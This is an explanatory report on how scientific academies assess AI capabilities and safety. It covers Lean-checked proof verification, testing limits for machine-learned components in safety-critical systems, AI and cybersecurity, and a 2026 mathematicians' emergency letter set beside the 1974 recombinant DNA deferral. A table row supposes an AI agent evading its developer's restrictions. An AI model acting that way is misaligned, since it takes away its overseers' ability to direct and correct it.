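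The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But no computer could determine whether the theorem OpenAI's model had proved was the one OpenAI had announced, so the committee had to. In early November, Douglas and colleagues were comparing the definitions in the code with those that physicists and mathematicians normally use, because even a flawless proof would not support OpenAI's claim if the definitions described the wrong object.

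The committee had finished assessing the first submission by 25 November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the theorem OpenAI first offered as its test was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. It accepted the result but criticised OpenAI for not properly crediting the earlier work the construction relies on.

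Physicists had also criticised the committee for withholding OpenAI's material while checking it. The committee replied that the problems it found justified a short delay, but that the people who apply such a rule should not also set it. It then released the rest of the material it had from OpenAI, marked as unassessed, and suggested that a professional society host a discussion of the rules.

The case is good evidence that outside experts can check a major AI result within a month, even when the developer chooses which experts to approach. They could work that fast because the question was precise and the computer had already checked the logic. An academy took two years or more to study AI and jobs, but that question cannot be written in a formal language such as Lean.

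If accepted, the proof shows that OpenAI could get an internal model to produce this result, which refutes anyone who thought AI never would. It doesn't show how often the model fails, how much a success costs, or whether a physicist using a public model could do anything similar.

OpenAI's other mathematics shows why the failures matter. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the company released 722 manuscripts in October from about 4,000 problems its model had attempted, or at most 18 manuscripts for every 100 problems. About half were unverified at release. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, adds that about 45 per cent of the papers came with Lean code, and that three of the papers without it had to be retracted because of a sign error. Even when a paper includes the code, readers need to check whether the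 AI has proved what its developer claims, and in many cases nobody had yet done so systematically.

To judge how good AI is at mathematics, an academy would have to look at the whole collection, including the problems the model failed to solve. It would do better to choose a set of problems in advance, so that the developer could not select only the successes. It would also have to record how much human help and computing each solution took. The Yang–Mills committee did not need to do any of this because it only had to decide whether one theorem was true and correctly described.

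### How to write a capability statement that lasts

A statement about what AI systems can do should give the date of its evidence. The biosecurity committee held its last public meeting in October 2024 and published its report in March 2025, so some of what it called current was already five months old. The gap was longer for ALPAC's report, which Pierce submitted in August 1965 and the academy published in 1966. Such delays mattered little for machine translation in the 1960s, but AI companies now release several new models in that time.

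The statement should also name the systems. ALPAC identified the machines and printed their output, so a reader today can see exactly what it was judging and why it was unimpressed. A claim about "no available AI-enabled biological tool" is much harder to check, because a reader has to guess which tools the committee looked at and whether anyone tried to improve them. A panel that says AI systems lack an ability should describe how hard experts tried to get the systems to show it.

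Finally, a report should list the findings that would change its conclusions. ALPAC could have advised the agencies to repeat the reading test in its evidence every few years and reconsider their funding once people understood raw machine translations nearly as well as human ones. This would have cost little and made it harder to treat a judgment about the machines of 1965 as permanent.

The biosecurity committee could have written something like: "By October 2024 we had found no published case of the models listed here designing a working virus. We do not know whether specialists could adapt them to do so. A working design for any virus, even one that infects only bacteria, would be a reason to review this conclusion." The September result would then have prompted a review without making the statement false.

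Academy committees disband, so this one asked the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute, which was then the US government's AI institute, to watch for the signs. In September 2026 Kearney still listed the March 2025 report among the academies' main work on AI, without mentioning the virus result. Other organisations repeat their assessments. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published a survey of AI and biology for winter 2025–26 and another for spring 2026. The spring edition reported steady, incremental progress since the previous one, including coding agents that made computational biology easier.

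## Judging whether AI systems are safe enough to use

A government may know what an AI system can do and still not know whether to let people rely on it. A program might read X-rays more accurately than most radiologists but miss a few tumours that any radiologist would spot. Whether a hospital should use it depends on how often it misses such tumours, how badly patients suffer as a result and whether the staff would catch the mistake.

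### What engineers mean by safe

Engineers call a system safe if the risk of harm from a stated use of it is tolerable. The National Academies gave this definition in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), their study of machines that can hurt people and that contain parts trained on data. Harm means injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, so a rare reactor meltdown and frequent car crashes can both be large risks. A risk is tolerable if it is below the level that society accepts in a particular context.

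By this definition nothing is perfectly safe, and the same aircraft can be safe enough for a military mission but not for paying passengers. The committee thought that engineers, companies, regulators and the public had to decide together how much risk to accept. People get hurt if they accept too much, but a limit that is too strict may block useful inventions; the Wright brothers, for example, accepted dangers that no airline would accept today.

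Safety is easy to confuse with three other things:

| Notion | The question it raises | How it differs from safety |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Does the system keep doing its job in the expected conditions? | A train that brakes at every minor fault is unreliable but may be safe |
| Security | Does the system withstand people who want to break or misuse it? | A car may drive safely among ordinary road signs but misread one that a vandal has altered |
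| Control of highly capable AI | Can people still direct, correct or shut down the system? | An AI agent with no machinery to operate could still evade its developer's restrictions |

Safety also depends on the whole system and the setting in which it is used. *Safety*, a chapter of a machine learning textbook, gives the example of medical software that suggests a dangerous dose of radiation. The software hurts someone only if a physician acts on the suggestion, so examining the software alone cannot establish that it is safe.

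The American academies have studied testing and computer security, but they have done very little work on the control of highly capable AI. Besides the machine-learning study, they published a 2023 report for the Air Force on testing systems that contain AI. They have worked on computer security for years, and the National Academies run a standing forum on it. The machine-learning committee left the wider debate about "AI safety" out of its study, though it insisted that the debate deserved serious attention. In its note on the subject, the committee mentions privacy, fairness and economic inequality, but not the possibility that people could lose control of an AI system.

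### Why learned components are hard to certify

The committee, chaired by the engineer George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, focused on physical systems, such as automated vehicles, medical robots and the power grid, rather than chatbots.

Safety engineers normally start by listing what could go wrong and estimating the risks. They then write requirements, build the system, and check that it meets the requirements and that the requirements were the right ones. In many industries they present the evidence as a "safety case", a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its intended setting. Systems built this way can be very safe. At the 2022 accident rate for commercial jets, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident.

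Machine learning disrupts the start of this process, when engineers would ordinarily write down what a component must do. Nobody can write a rule that picks out every image containing a pedestrian, so engineers train the component on labelled images instead. According to the National Academies, those examples are in effect its specification. The specification is always incomplete, because no collection of images covers every combination of street, weather and clothing.

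Neural network components are also harder to check than ordinary software. Engineers can prove mathematically that some ordinary programs meet their specifications, but for neural networks such proofs work mainly on small networks and simple collections of images. The National Academies judged these methods to be orders of magnitude short of handling the best vision systems and considered it infeasible to extend them to large language models. Many of the proofs also cover only small artificial changes to an image, not natural ones such as fog, which a self-driving car has to handle.

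Engineers have to rely on testing, but a component can pass a test for the wrong reason. One system that seemed to distinguish bears from dogs was relying on the snow behind the bears. It could do well on any test that used similar photographs and then fail on a bear without snow behind it. Large networks are so difficult to interpret that engineers cannot simply inspect them for such errors.

Many of the safety standards used for certification do not directly consider machine learning, and some forbid certain uses of it. Most also require a manufacturer to test and recertify a system after changing it. Yet the committee wanted manufacturers to keep retraining learned components as the components encountered new things. Because a small change in the training data can have large effects on behaviour, earlier test results may no longer apply after each round of retraining.

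Frueh (2025) reported in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* that, according to Pappas, machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 per cent accuracy, while engineers of safety-critical systems want an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) had already argued that celebrated image and speech systems failed orders of magnitude more often than certified critical systems, even on familiar inputs.

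The 97 per cent accuracy figure can be compared only roughly with the committee's safety target. The figure, from a 2019 paper, is the share of benchmark photographs that a program labelled correctly, while engineers usually state safety targets as dangerous failures per hour of operation. A car's cameras take many images a second, and one misread image often does no harm because the next one corrects it. But even a program with 99.9 per cent accuracy would make a million times more errors than the target allows, so newer vision models alone are unlikely to meet it.

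### When inputs differ from the training data

All these figures assume that a system will meet the same kinds of input in use as in training. Engineers call a mismatch between the two "distribution shift", and the committee gave three causes:

- The training data left out some of the conditions in which the system has to work. A program that learned stop signs from clear photographs may not recognise one in a snowstorm.
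- The engineers trained the system partly on simulations, often because real examples were too rare or dangerous to collect, and the simulations differ from reality.
- Rare cases become common. Training usually reduces the average error, which favours frequent cases over unusual ones. A program trained at a university hospital may therefore do worse at a hospital for military veterans, whose patients have a different mix of illnesses.

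How much performance drops depends on the task. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* found that performance fell only gradually as inputs became less familiar. The National Academies committee described a robot whose success at grasping objects fell drastically when the scene or the shape of its gripper changed.

One remedy is for the system to recognise unfamiliar inputs and respond cautiously. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), safety researchers at the University of York, reviewed methods for this and reported growing interest among developers and safety engineers. These methods can fail because networks learn only the features they need for their training task. If a new kind of vehicle differs from cars in a way that never varied in the training data, the network may classify it as an ordinary car without flagging it as unfamiliar.

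Such a detector's performance is also hard to measure. Once engineers have examples of a new object, they will usually want to train the system on them, and then the object is no longer new. They can hold some examples back for testing, but they cannot check before release whether those examples resemble the new objects that will appear afterwards.

Restricting when and where a system operates reduces risk but does not eliminate it. A manufacturer might allow its driving software to run only on motorways, by day and in good weather. The car then has to detect fog, and if it uses a learned vision system to do so, that system will sometimes be wrong too.

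### What testing alone can show

Suppose that engineers run n independent trials of a system and it never fails. Let p be the unknown chance of failure in one trial. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is small if p is large. The engineers can therefore look for the value of p at which an unbroken run of successes would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, for example, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the system fails less than about 1 per cent of the time.

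The same bound works for hours of operation if failures occur at a steady rate:

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one system | Time for 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| One in a million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Testing can be enough for a modest safety target. Safety standards grade systems from level 1, which might suit traffic lights, to level 4, for equipment such as aircraft flight controls. A manufacturer with a large fleet could perhaps show through testing that its systems meet the lower levels, but not that they fail at most once in a billion hours.

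Even these figures are optimistic. A system that just meets the target, failing on average once in a billion hours, has only a 5 per cent chance of running for three billion hours without a failure. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, it would need a true failure rate about 28 times lower than the target. If it fails once during the test, the engineers need about 4.7 billion hours in total to support the same claim. If they then repair the fault by retraining the system, they have, strictly speaking, a new system with no test record.

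The bound also applies only to the test conditions. Three billion hours of driving in Californian sunshine would provide little evidence about driving in a Norwegian winter.

This does not mean that learned components are necessarily dangerous. The same arithmetic applies to an ordinary flight computer, but engineers can supplement its test results with knowledge of how it works, proofs of some properties of its program and long experience of similar designs. They have much less of this evidence for a large neural network.

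### What the committee offered instead

The committee's main answer was to design the rest of the system to catch the learned component's mistakes, instead of expecting that component to be good enough by itself. If a car's camera system misses a pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters, its radar misses one once in 100,000, and the misses are unrelated, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in a billion encounters. Showing that the sensors are at least that good would take 30,000 encounters without a miss for the camera and 300,000 for the radar, while testing the combined system directly would take three billion.

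The calculation assumes that the two sensors fail for unrelated reasons. If heavy snow blinds both in even one encounter in a million, the car will miss pedestrians about a thousand times as often as calculated. Engineers therefore have to look for shared causes of failure, which is difficult when they do not fully understand one of the components.

The car should also act on its uncertainty. If its vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car can slow down and take more images before reaching it. According to Frueh, committee member Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, told a webinar that systems should detect when a mistake is likely and switch to a more reliable backup.

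The committee proposed training and testing systems on a catalogue of scenarios, such as turning across a pedestrian crossing or joining a motorway in the rain. Engineers would set stricter error targets for the scenarios where mistakes do the most harm, and collect enough data to meet each target. A separate team would gather the test data. Several teams could also write the requirements independently, and close agreement among them would be a good sign.

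This would stop developers from using a good average to hide poor results in dangerous situations. The committee wanted the catalogue to be exhaustive, but it also warned that systems on public roads will always encounter situations nobody foresaw, so a catalogue can only reduce the number of surprises.

The committee also wanted something like a driving test for automated vehicles. A United Nations regulation already sets one for systems that keep a car in its lane. Because no test track can reproduce every condition, the National Academies called for "digital twins", detailed simulations of a vehicle and its surroundings. Simulation is also a source of distribution shift, so engineers would use the test track to check whether the simulation was realistic. This check works for a radar's known quirks, but less well for situations that nobody thought to test on the track.

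Manufacturers would have to show that a system was safe enough before it came into broad use, and keep monitoring it afterwards. They would report crashes and near misses to an independent, publicly funded body, which would analyse the causes and publish the results. Experts would keep changing the test scenarios so that manufacturers could not design a system just to pass the tests. These changes would probably affect carmakers more than aircraft manufacturers, because American aviation regulators usually get involved early in development, while road-safety regulators get involved near the end.

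Monitoring AI systems in use can provide evidence from far more hours of operation than testing can. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would accumulate three billion hours in just over eight years. But the public would bear the risk during that time, and the software would have changed many times by the end.

#### The research agenda

The committee listed ten gaps in research, which fall roughly into four groups:

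- **Data.** Engineers need better tools for specifying and collecting training data. They also need public data sets that divide a task into scenarios and rate the harm a mistake could do in each.
- **Learning.** Researchers should develop algorithms that cope with changing conditions, ways to catch false clues such as the snow behind the bears, and explanations of a component's output that do not take so much labour to produce.
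- **Uncertainty.** A component is well calibrated if the predictions it rates as 99 per cent certain come true 99 per cent of the time. Methods exist for simple labels, but not for complex predictions such as the paths of all the cyclists near a car.
- **Checking.** Mathematical proofs have to work on much larger networks, and engineers need ways to evaluate whole systems in use, with measures suited to each task.

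The largest gap is probably in evaluating whole systems. Researchers have mostly studied whether a learned component works in expected conditions. They have recently begun to pay more attention to slightly unusual conditions, but they have done very little work on whether a system can recover from unexpected ones. A car's safety depends on all three abilities, and on how the learned component interacts with the brakes, the other sensors and the driver.

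### Attackers, defenders and AI

The 3/n bound assumes that difficult conditions turn up by chance. An attacker looks for a condition that makes a system fail, so a long record of success is much less reassuring against attacks. The machine-learning committee left security to other studies. In June 2026, the rapid expert consultation *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* examined how AI changes the balance between attackers and defenders.

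Bliss and colleagues judged that AI was likely to favour attackers in the near term. Defenders have to protect every part of a system all the time, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. AI can also reduce the number of steps in much of an attacker's work, such as finding weaknesses and deceiving people, so that attacks take less time, money and skill. It does less to speed up the work of defenders, who have to confirm that alerts are real, coordinate several teams and install repairs without breaking anything.

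The asymmetry between attackers and defenders is much older than AI, so it can't by itself explain why AI would make matters worse. The argument therefore depends on the claim about speed. The authors agree that AI also helps defenders find and fix flaws faster, but a hospital that receives a repair within an hour still has to make sure that installing it won't shut down equipment in the wards. The claim about speed is plausible for organisations like that, but less so for a company that runs all its software itself and can update it overnight.

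In the longer term, the authors thought, AI might favour defenders. Many organisations now check their security only occasionally. With AI, they could continuously search for flaws, repair them and watch for intruders, using an up-to-date picture of their own systems. Attackers would find this advantage hard to copy because they cannot see a target's systems as fully as its owner can. An organisation that does not know what equipment it has would gain much less.

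The authors did not expect this to happen automatically. They compared the present with the late 1990s, when companies rushed to connect computers to the internet and neglected security, which was harder to measure and demonstrate than new features. It took major incidents, followed by regulation, reporting rules and cyber insurance, to change companies' incentives. Paul England, one of the authors, said in the press release that the central task was to shorten the time before defenders gain the advantage.

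They gave no dates for that interval. Bliss, interviewed in ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026), said its length depended on coordination, public-private partnership and incentives, including investment. That is reasonable as policy thinking, but it makes the forecast hard to test, because a bad year for defenders would fit the near-term prediction and a later improvement would fit the long-term one.

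#### Restricting the strongest models

Governments and developers could try to keep the most capable models away from attackers by controlling who may use them, limiting their distribution or restricting hardware exports. Bliss and colleagues thought such measures might slow the spread of dangerous abilities and gain time, but doubted that they would be comprehensive or last long, partly because developers in several countries release models that anyone can download. They argued that in the long run security would depend more on systems that can withstand attacks.

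While the three were writing, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a frontier model it initially released only to a limited group because of its potentially dangerous abilities. Bliss told ASU News that the three did not think limiting a technology's release was enough.

Restrictions can still be useful, depending on what defenders do with the extra time. If a freely available model matches a restricted one after six months, an organisation that repairs its systems within three months has benefited, while one that takes two years has gained very little. A government that restricts a model without helping slow organisations make repairs faster is mostly postponing the problem.

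#### Judging a balance that nobody can measure

The paper admitted that measurement lagged behind AI's abilities in this field. It also pointed out that generative models come with no clear guarantees about their behavior, which even experts cannot always predict or explain. Officials therefore struggle to decide how strongly to respond.

The lag in measurement also affects the report's main judgment, that attackers will gain first. The statement of task referred to "the current lack of reliable metrics for cybersecurity" and included the question of what could be used to track the advantage of attackers or defenders. Without such a measure, the judgment rests mainly on reasoning about how the two sides work, not on an observed trend.

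Better tests of AI models would fill only part of the gap, because they measure ability, not risk. Officials could learn more by tracking how soon criminals exploit a newly announced flaw and how long organisations take to repair it. If the first period shrank faster than the second, attackers would be gaining an advantage. Bliss favoured continuous rapid assessments of AI, and regular figures like these would let officials compare each assessment with the last.

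### How firmly the two publications speak

Although the cybersecurity consultation represents only its three authors, it makes bolder claims about the future than the National Academies' machine-learning report does. It hedges its forecasts with "likely" and "may", but it also calls AI "a turning point for cybersecurity" and treats the direction of change as clear. The machine-learning report mostly describes the present. It states flatly that current learned components "fall short of safety-critical standards", and published error rates and the known limits of proof and testing support that claim.

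The machine-learning committee, unlike the consultation, could offer formal findings and conclusions, but the National Academies barred both from making recommendations. The committee still wrote that learned components "must be redesigned" to keep a verified level of accuracy wherever they operate, and it introduced some of its other advice with "the committee believes".

The committee described the state of knowledge at the end of 2024, so officials should recheck its view that language models were not ready for safety-critical uses, though the arithmetic of testing will still hold. A regulator could reasonably rely on the report to refuse approval for a car whose only protection against hitting pedestrians is a camera system that relies on machine learning.

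The consultation is a good reason to help organisations repair their software faster, which would be worth doing even if the forecast about attackers were wrong. It is a weaker reason for expensive measures that make sense only if the forecast is right.

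## Warning a government before a study exists

Even a rapid expert consultation needs authors, reviewers and funding, and scientists who think a danger is close may not want to wait for one. On 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians wrote to Paul Nurse, the president of Britain's Royal Society, asking the Society to declare the pace of AI development an emergency.

### Warnings and what they resemble

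To warn people is to tell them that serious harm may be coming, so that they can act before the evidence is complete.

A scientific assessment sets out what existing research supports and may conclude that there is little to fear. A recommendation names an action and preferably someone to take it, whereas people can give a warning without knowing what anyone should do. A campaign is an organised effort to obtain a particular decision, and it usually continues until the campaigners win or give up.

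The Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, a British body, published an assessment of AI in October 2026. *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026) quotes the academy's announcement. The academy expected AI to do more and more technical mathematical work, but thought people would still have to pick promising questions and judge whether the results were reliable. It discussed risks as well as opportunities, and its priorities included education and independent verification, but nothing in the quoted announcement suggests an emergency.

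The 42 mathematicians used one text to warn about AI, recommend that the Royal Society make a declaration, and invite other mathematicians to add their names, as campaigners do.

### An academy and its members

Academies can issue public statements in their own name, alone or jointly, as some do before G7 and G20 summits. Members who write together speak only for themselves, however distinguished. The 42 Fellows who wrote as mathematicians made up about 2 per cent of the Society's fellowship, so it would be wrong to report their view as the Society's. That share understates their support, though, because most Fellows work in other sciences.

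It is not always clear whether a letter gives an academy's position or only that of some of its fellows. In November 2025 a group of scientists wrote to the Prime Minister "as Fellows of the Royal Society, the UK's academy of science" about their concern over a review of the school curriculum. The Society put the text on its own website as the Royal Society's *Letter to the Prime Minister* (2025), and a civil servant could easily take it for the academy's position. The mathematicians' letter is harder to misread, since they addressed it to the Society and published it elsewhere.

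Meetings cause the same confusion about whose views are being expressed. The National Academy of Sciences' *2024 US UK Forum on Science in the Age of AI* (2025), a summary of a joint British and American forum, includes a note that its comments and recommendations are the speakers' and not necessarily those of either academy.

### The letter of September 2026

In the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, the signatories expressed "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and its implications for humanity and civilisation. According to the covering note, *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026), all 42 were Fellows or Foreign Members of the Society. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* (2026) counted almost 200 signatories a day later. By mid-November another 500 mathematicians had endorsed the letter, according to Luckhurst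 (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*

The mathematicians wanted the Society to call the situation an emergency publicly and to use its authority to convince the government and the media. Коваленко (2026), in *МАТЕМАТИКИ ГОВОРЯТЬ ПРО НАДЗВИЧАЙНУ ЗАГРОЗУ ВІД ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of the news coverage, adds that they proposed no plan for regulation and no moratorium. Their reasoning went roughly like this:

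1. In three months, the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic had gone from the level of a strong student to solving several open research questions. One result concerned the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.
2. The models now matched leading mathematicians in many areas and would quite probably surpass them before long.
3. AI would also improve quickly in more dangerous fields, such as computer attacks, autonomous weapons, biological and chemical agents, and disinformation.
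4. Warnings from the heads of AI companies, several of whom had called for a slowdown, were therefore not just exaggeration.
5. If society recognised the danger only once everyone could see the consequences, it would be too late to respond.

The signatories are excellent witnesses for the first two steps. Green (2026) argued in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that mathematicians could see AI's progress for themselves, perhaps better than other scientists, and so could answer people who suspected the AI companies of hype. OpenAI announced its Yang–Mills proof less than six weeks after the letter.

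The third step is the weakest. A computer can check both a formal proof and whether an attempt to break into a server worked, so progress in mathematics is a fairly good reason to expect progress in hacking. It is weaker evidence about biology, where somebody has to do the experiment, and the trial by Hong and colleagues left it unclear how much AI helps with that. Mathematicians have no special knowledge of how easily an AI's skill carries over from their subject to a laboratory or a battlefield.

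Mathematicians had themselves warned against this kind of inference three months earlier, in the Leiden Declaration. According to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026), they complained that AI companies had a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products could do, and objected to publicity that treats particular mathematical tasks as a measure of general reasoning. The declaration and the September letter are compatible, since a company can exaggerate a real danger. But anyone who accepted the June declaration should want separate evidence about weapons and disinformation before accepting the letter.

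#### Independence without a panel

The signatories declared that none of them had "any significant involvement with AI companies". Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians and also a Fellow, supported the letter but could not sign it because he had collaborated with the industry. The rule resembles an academy's conflict-of-interest policy, but the signatories apparently applied it to themselves and did not define "significant" in their opening statement.

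The rule also doesn't address other personal stakes. The AI systems that alarmed the signatories are taking over work that mathematicians have built their careers on, so a sceptic could suspect the signatories of wanting to slow AI down for their own benefit. The American academies would probably treat this as a bias and balance the panel to offset it. An open letter has no such balance, because only people who agree with it sign.

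A signature count is weak evidence because it shows how many people agreed with a letter but not how many read it and declined to sign.

### A conference about something else

The Society does not appear to have declared an emergency, and any formal answer Nurse sent the signatories does not appear to be public. On 29 October the Society held a meeting in London called *Mathematics in the age of AI*. About 300 people filled the room and at least 700 more followed online. Luckhurst wrote in Times Higher Education that it was "unclear whether a conference is the response [the signatories] had in mind".

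There is some reason to think the meeting was a response to the letter. It took place six weeks later, and Ben Green, who had publicised the letter, organised it with Jon Keating, a fellow mathematician at Oxford. But *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*, an article in the mathematics magazine Plus, attributed the meeting to "the recent events in the world of maths", which covers much more than the letter.

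The programme also points to a different purpose. *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), a post on the American blog Number 10, which has no connection to Downing Street, quotes the Society's description. Speakers discussed how mathematicians could use AI to make discoveries and check proofs, why human understanding still matters, and what would happen to publishing, recognition and early-career researchers. The description does not mention the letter, human extinction or advice to the government. The summary note of 16 November records "the range of views expressed", so it is not a verdict by the Society or the attendees.

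The meeting fits another text much better. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* describes it as a protest about the gap between the technology industry and their field. It had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Proofs and Prompts also published a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who argued that the idea of a valid proof had always changed with new tools and that the medallists' objections "will not age well".

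The medallists were worried about what AI companies were doing to mathematics, while the 42 were worried about how AI might affect everyone. The October meeting was a sensible way for an academy to address the medallists' concern. It did little to address the broader one, because experts on security, biology and government would have to judge most of it, and the Society had invited people to talk about mathematics.

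### What the American academies published that month

Eight days after the letter, the news office of the US National Academies published an article on AI safety. Kearney acknowledged that worries about the newest models had been "dominating headlines of late" and listed what the academies had already done: their reports on jobs and biotechnology, the cybersecurity consultation, and a group of experts who in 2024 had considered how scientists could use AI responsibly. Neil Shubin, president of the National Academy of Sciences, said that the academies were "continually seeking opportunities" to explore how to pursue and apply AI safely. The article contains no warning and no view on whether AI is developing too fast.

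This approach lets readers trace most of what the academies tell them to a text that experts wrote and others reviewed. But the committees had finished both reports by March 2025, long before the progress that alarmed the mathematicians. An official who read the article that week to find out whether the danger had grown would have learned only what the academies thought about earlier systems and narrower questions.

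The academies may also have been cautious because their dispute with President Trump over federal money was still unresolved, and a warning about an industry that the administration favoured could have made it worse. Nothing in the article shows that the dispute influenced it, and an academy without such a dispute might well have published the same thing.

### The precedent of 1974

The American academy once issued a warning before any study existed. In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Scientists at a conference in June 1973 were uneasy about some experiments this made possible, and the meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, asked the academy to look into them. The academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already postponed an experiment of this kind.

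Berg and ten colleagues published their answer as a letter in the journal *Science* in July 1974, under the name of the academy's Committee on Recombinant DNA Molecules. They asked scientists everywhere to join them in voluntarily deferring two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or for making toxins, if those bacteria did not already carry them, or giving them new combinations of resistance;
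- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell.

They asked scientists to be careful about joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, but did not ask them to defer it. They also asked the head of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee on the hazards and write guidelines, and they proposed an international conference.

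The committee had very little evidence. It knew that researchers mostly used *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut and can exchange DNA with other bacteria, so a dangerous gene might spread, but nobody had shown that it would. The members said their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and admitted that scientists might have to give up worthwhile experiments.

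As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with some lawyers and journalists present. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead if the precautions, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, matched the estimated danger. A few experiments stayed off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued binding rules for the researchers it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms did not appear.

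A warning can be reasonable even if the harm never comes. In 1974 nobody could have known that the danger was small, though some scientists, including James Watson, who had signed the letter, later considered the whole episode an overreaction. The deferral held up a short list of experiments for seven months, though the rules that followed slowed some research for longer.

#### How far the likeness goes

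| | 1974 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 11 members of an academy committee, several of whom did this kind of research | 42 mathematicians without significant ties to AI companies |
| Addressed to | Other researchers and the main funder | The president of an academy |
| Request | Defer two types of experiment | Declare an emergency and tell the government and the media |
| Evidence | How bacteria exchange genes | Rapid progress in mathematics |
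| What followed | A conference on the hazards, then safety rules | A conference on AI in mathematics |

In both letters, specialists warned of a danger before anyone had measured it. They had noticed a sudden change in what was technically possible and thought that outsiders had not grasped it. If they had waited for proof, it might have come only from an accident.

The two warnings differ most in who could act on them. Berg's committee asked scientists to stop work that its own members did, and most of the laboratories depended on public funders who could enforce the request. Competing companies in several countries, rather than the 42 mathematicians, build AI systems, mostly with private money. Each company has a reason to carry on if it expects the others to. The 1976 rules did not bind companies that took no federal money, but this mattered little because universities did nearly all the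 research then.

The 1974 request was also much more precise. A biologist could tell from the letter whether a planned experiment was on the list, while a minister who accepted that AI was an emergency would still have to work out which models to worry about and what to do about them. Researchers could resume the deferred experiments once someone had evaluated the hazards or found a way to contain them, but the 42 did not say what would end the AI emergency.

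A closer parallel would be a letter in which leading researchers at AI companies name particular kinds of training run and promise not to do them until a conference has agreed on precautions. An academy could host that conference, as the US National Academy of Sciences did at Asilomar, but it could not make competitors attend.

### Should an academy warn early?

The case for an early warning by the academy itself has four premises.

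Some dangers can develop before a full study is finished, as the American study of AI and jobs shows. But an academy has options between a four-year study and an immediate warning. The Royal Society could have asked a small group to produce a short reviewed paper, like an American rapid expert consultation, within a month or two.

Experts can recognise a danger before they can document it. Berg's committee had good grounds for concern without data, but its members were experts on the thing they were worried about. For AI, somebody has to decide which experts count, and mathematicians, security specialists and economists may give different answers.

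Officials listen to an academy when they would ignore individuals, which is presumably why the 42 wrote to Nurse instead of directly to a minister. An academy has this influence partly because it usually speaks only after a panel has examined the evidence, so each unreviewed warning reduces the trust that makes its warnings effective.

Whether a false alarm does less harm than a missed disaster depends on how people respond to it. If they put off a few experiments for seven months, it clearly does less harm. If they stop developing a technology that could also cure diseases, this is much less clear. A government that has given up a lot because of one false alarm may also ignore the next warning.

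These premises support an early warning if it is narrow, comes from people who know the subject, and is cheap for the government to act on. They support a general declaration much less.

#### The honest broker

The political scientist Roger Pielke offers a more basic objection. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), he distinguishes four roles for a scientist in public life. A pure scientist publishes research and takes no interest in its use. A science arbiter answers factual questions from decision-makers. An issue advocate tries to narrow decision-makers' choice to a preferred option. An honest broker tries to widen or clarify that choice by setting out the available options and the probable results of each.

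Pielke objects to "stealth" advocacy, in which scientists present a political preference as if it followed from the science, but accepts advocacy in general because democracies need people to argue for causes. Pielke also thinks the role of honest broker suits a committee with varied members better than a single person, which makes an academy a natural place for it.

On this view, the 42 did nothing wrong by writing, because they argued openly, under their own names, for something they wanted. But the Society would be wrong to simply adopt their conclusion. It could instead describe ministers' options and estimate the effects of each. These might include requiring tests before a model's release, imposing a delay between models, spending more on defences, or carrying on as before.

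Somebody has to choose which options go on a list, and that choice can steer a minister as effectively as open advocacy. A list of options is also useless to people who do not know they have a decision to make. A warning can prompt them to start discussing the options.

Pielke's own framework allows for the second reply. In his example, people are in a building as a tornado approaches. They all want to live, so a reliable report of where the tornado is heading settles what they should do, and nobody needs a broker. Information can settle a question this way if people share the same aim and the facts are reasonably certain. The first condition partly holds for AI, since hardly anyone wants it to cause a catastrophe, but people disagree about how much benefit to give up for safety. The second does not hold. A forecaster can track a tornado by radar, but no instrument can check the widely quoted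 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a decade, which Luckhurst traces to AI executives.

### Can "emergency" be a scientific finding?

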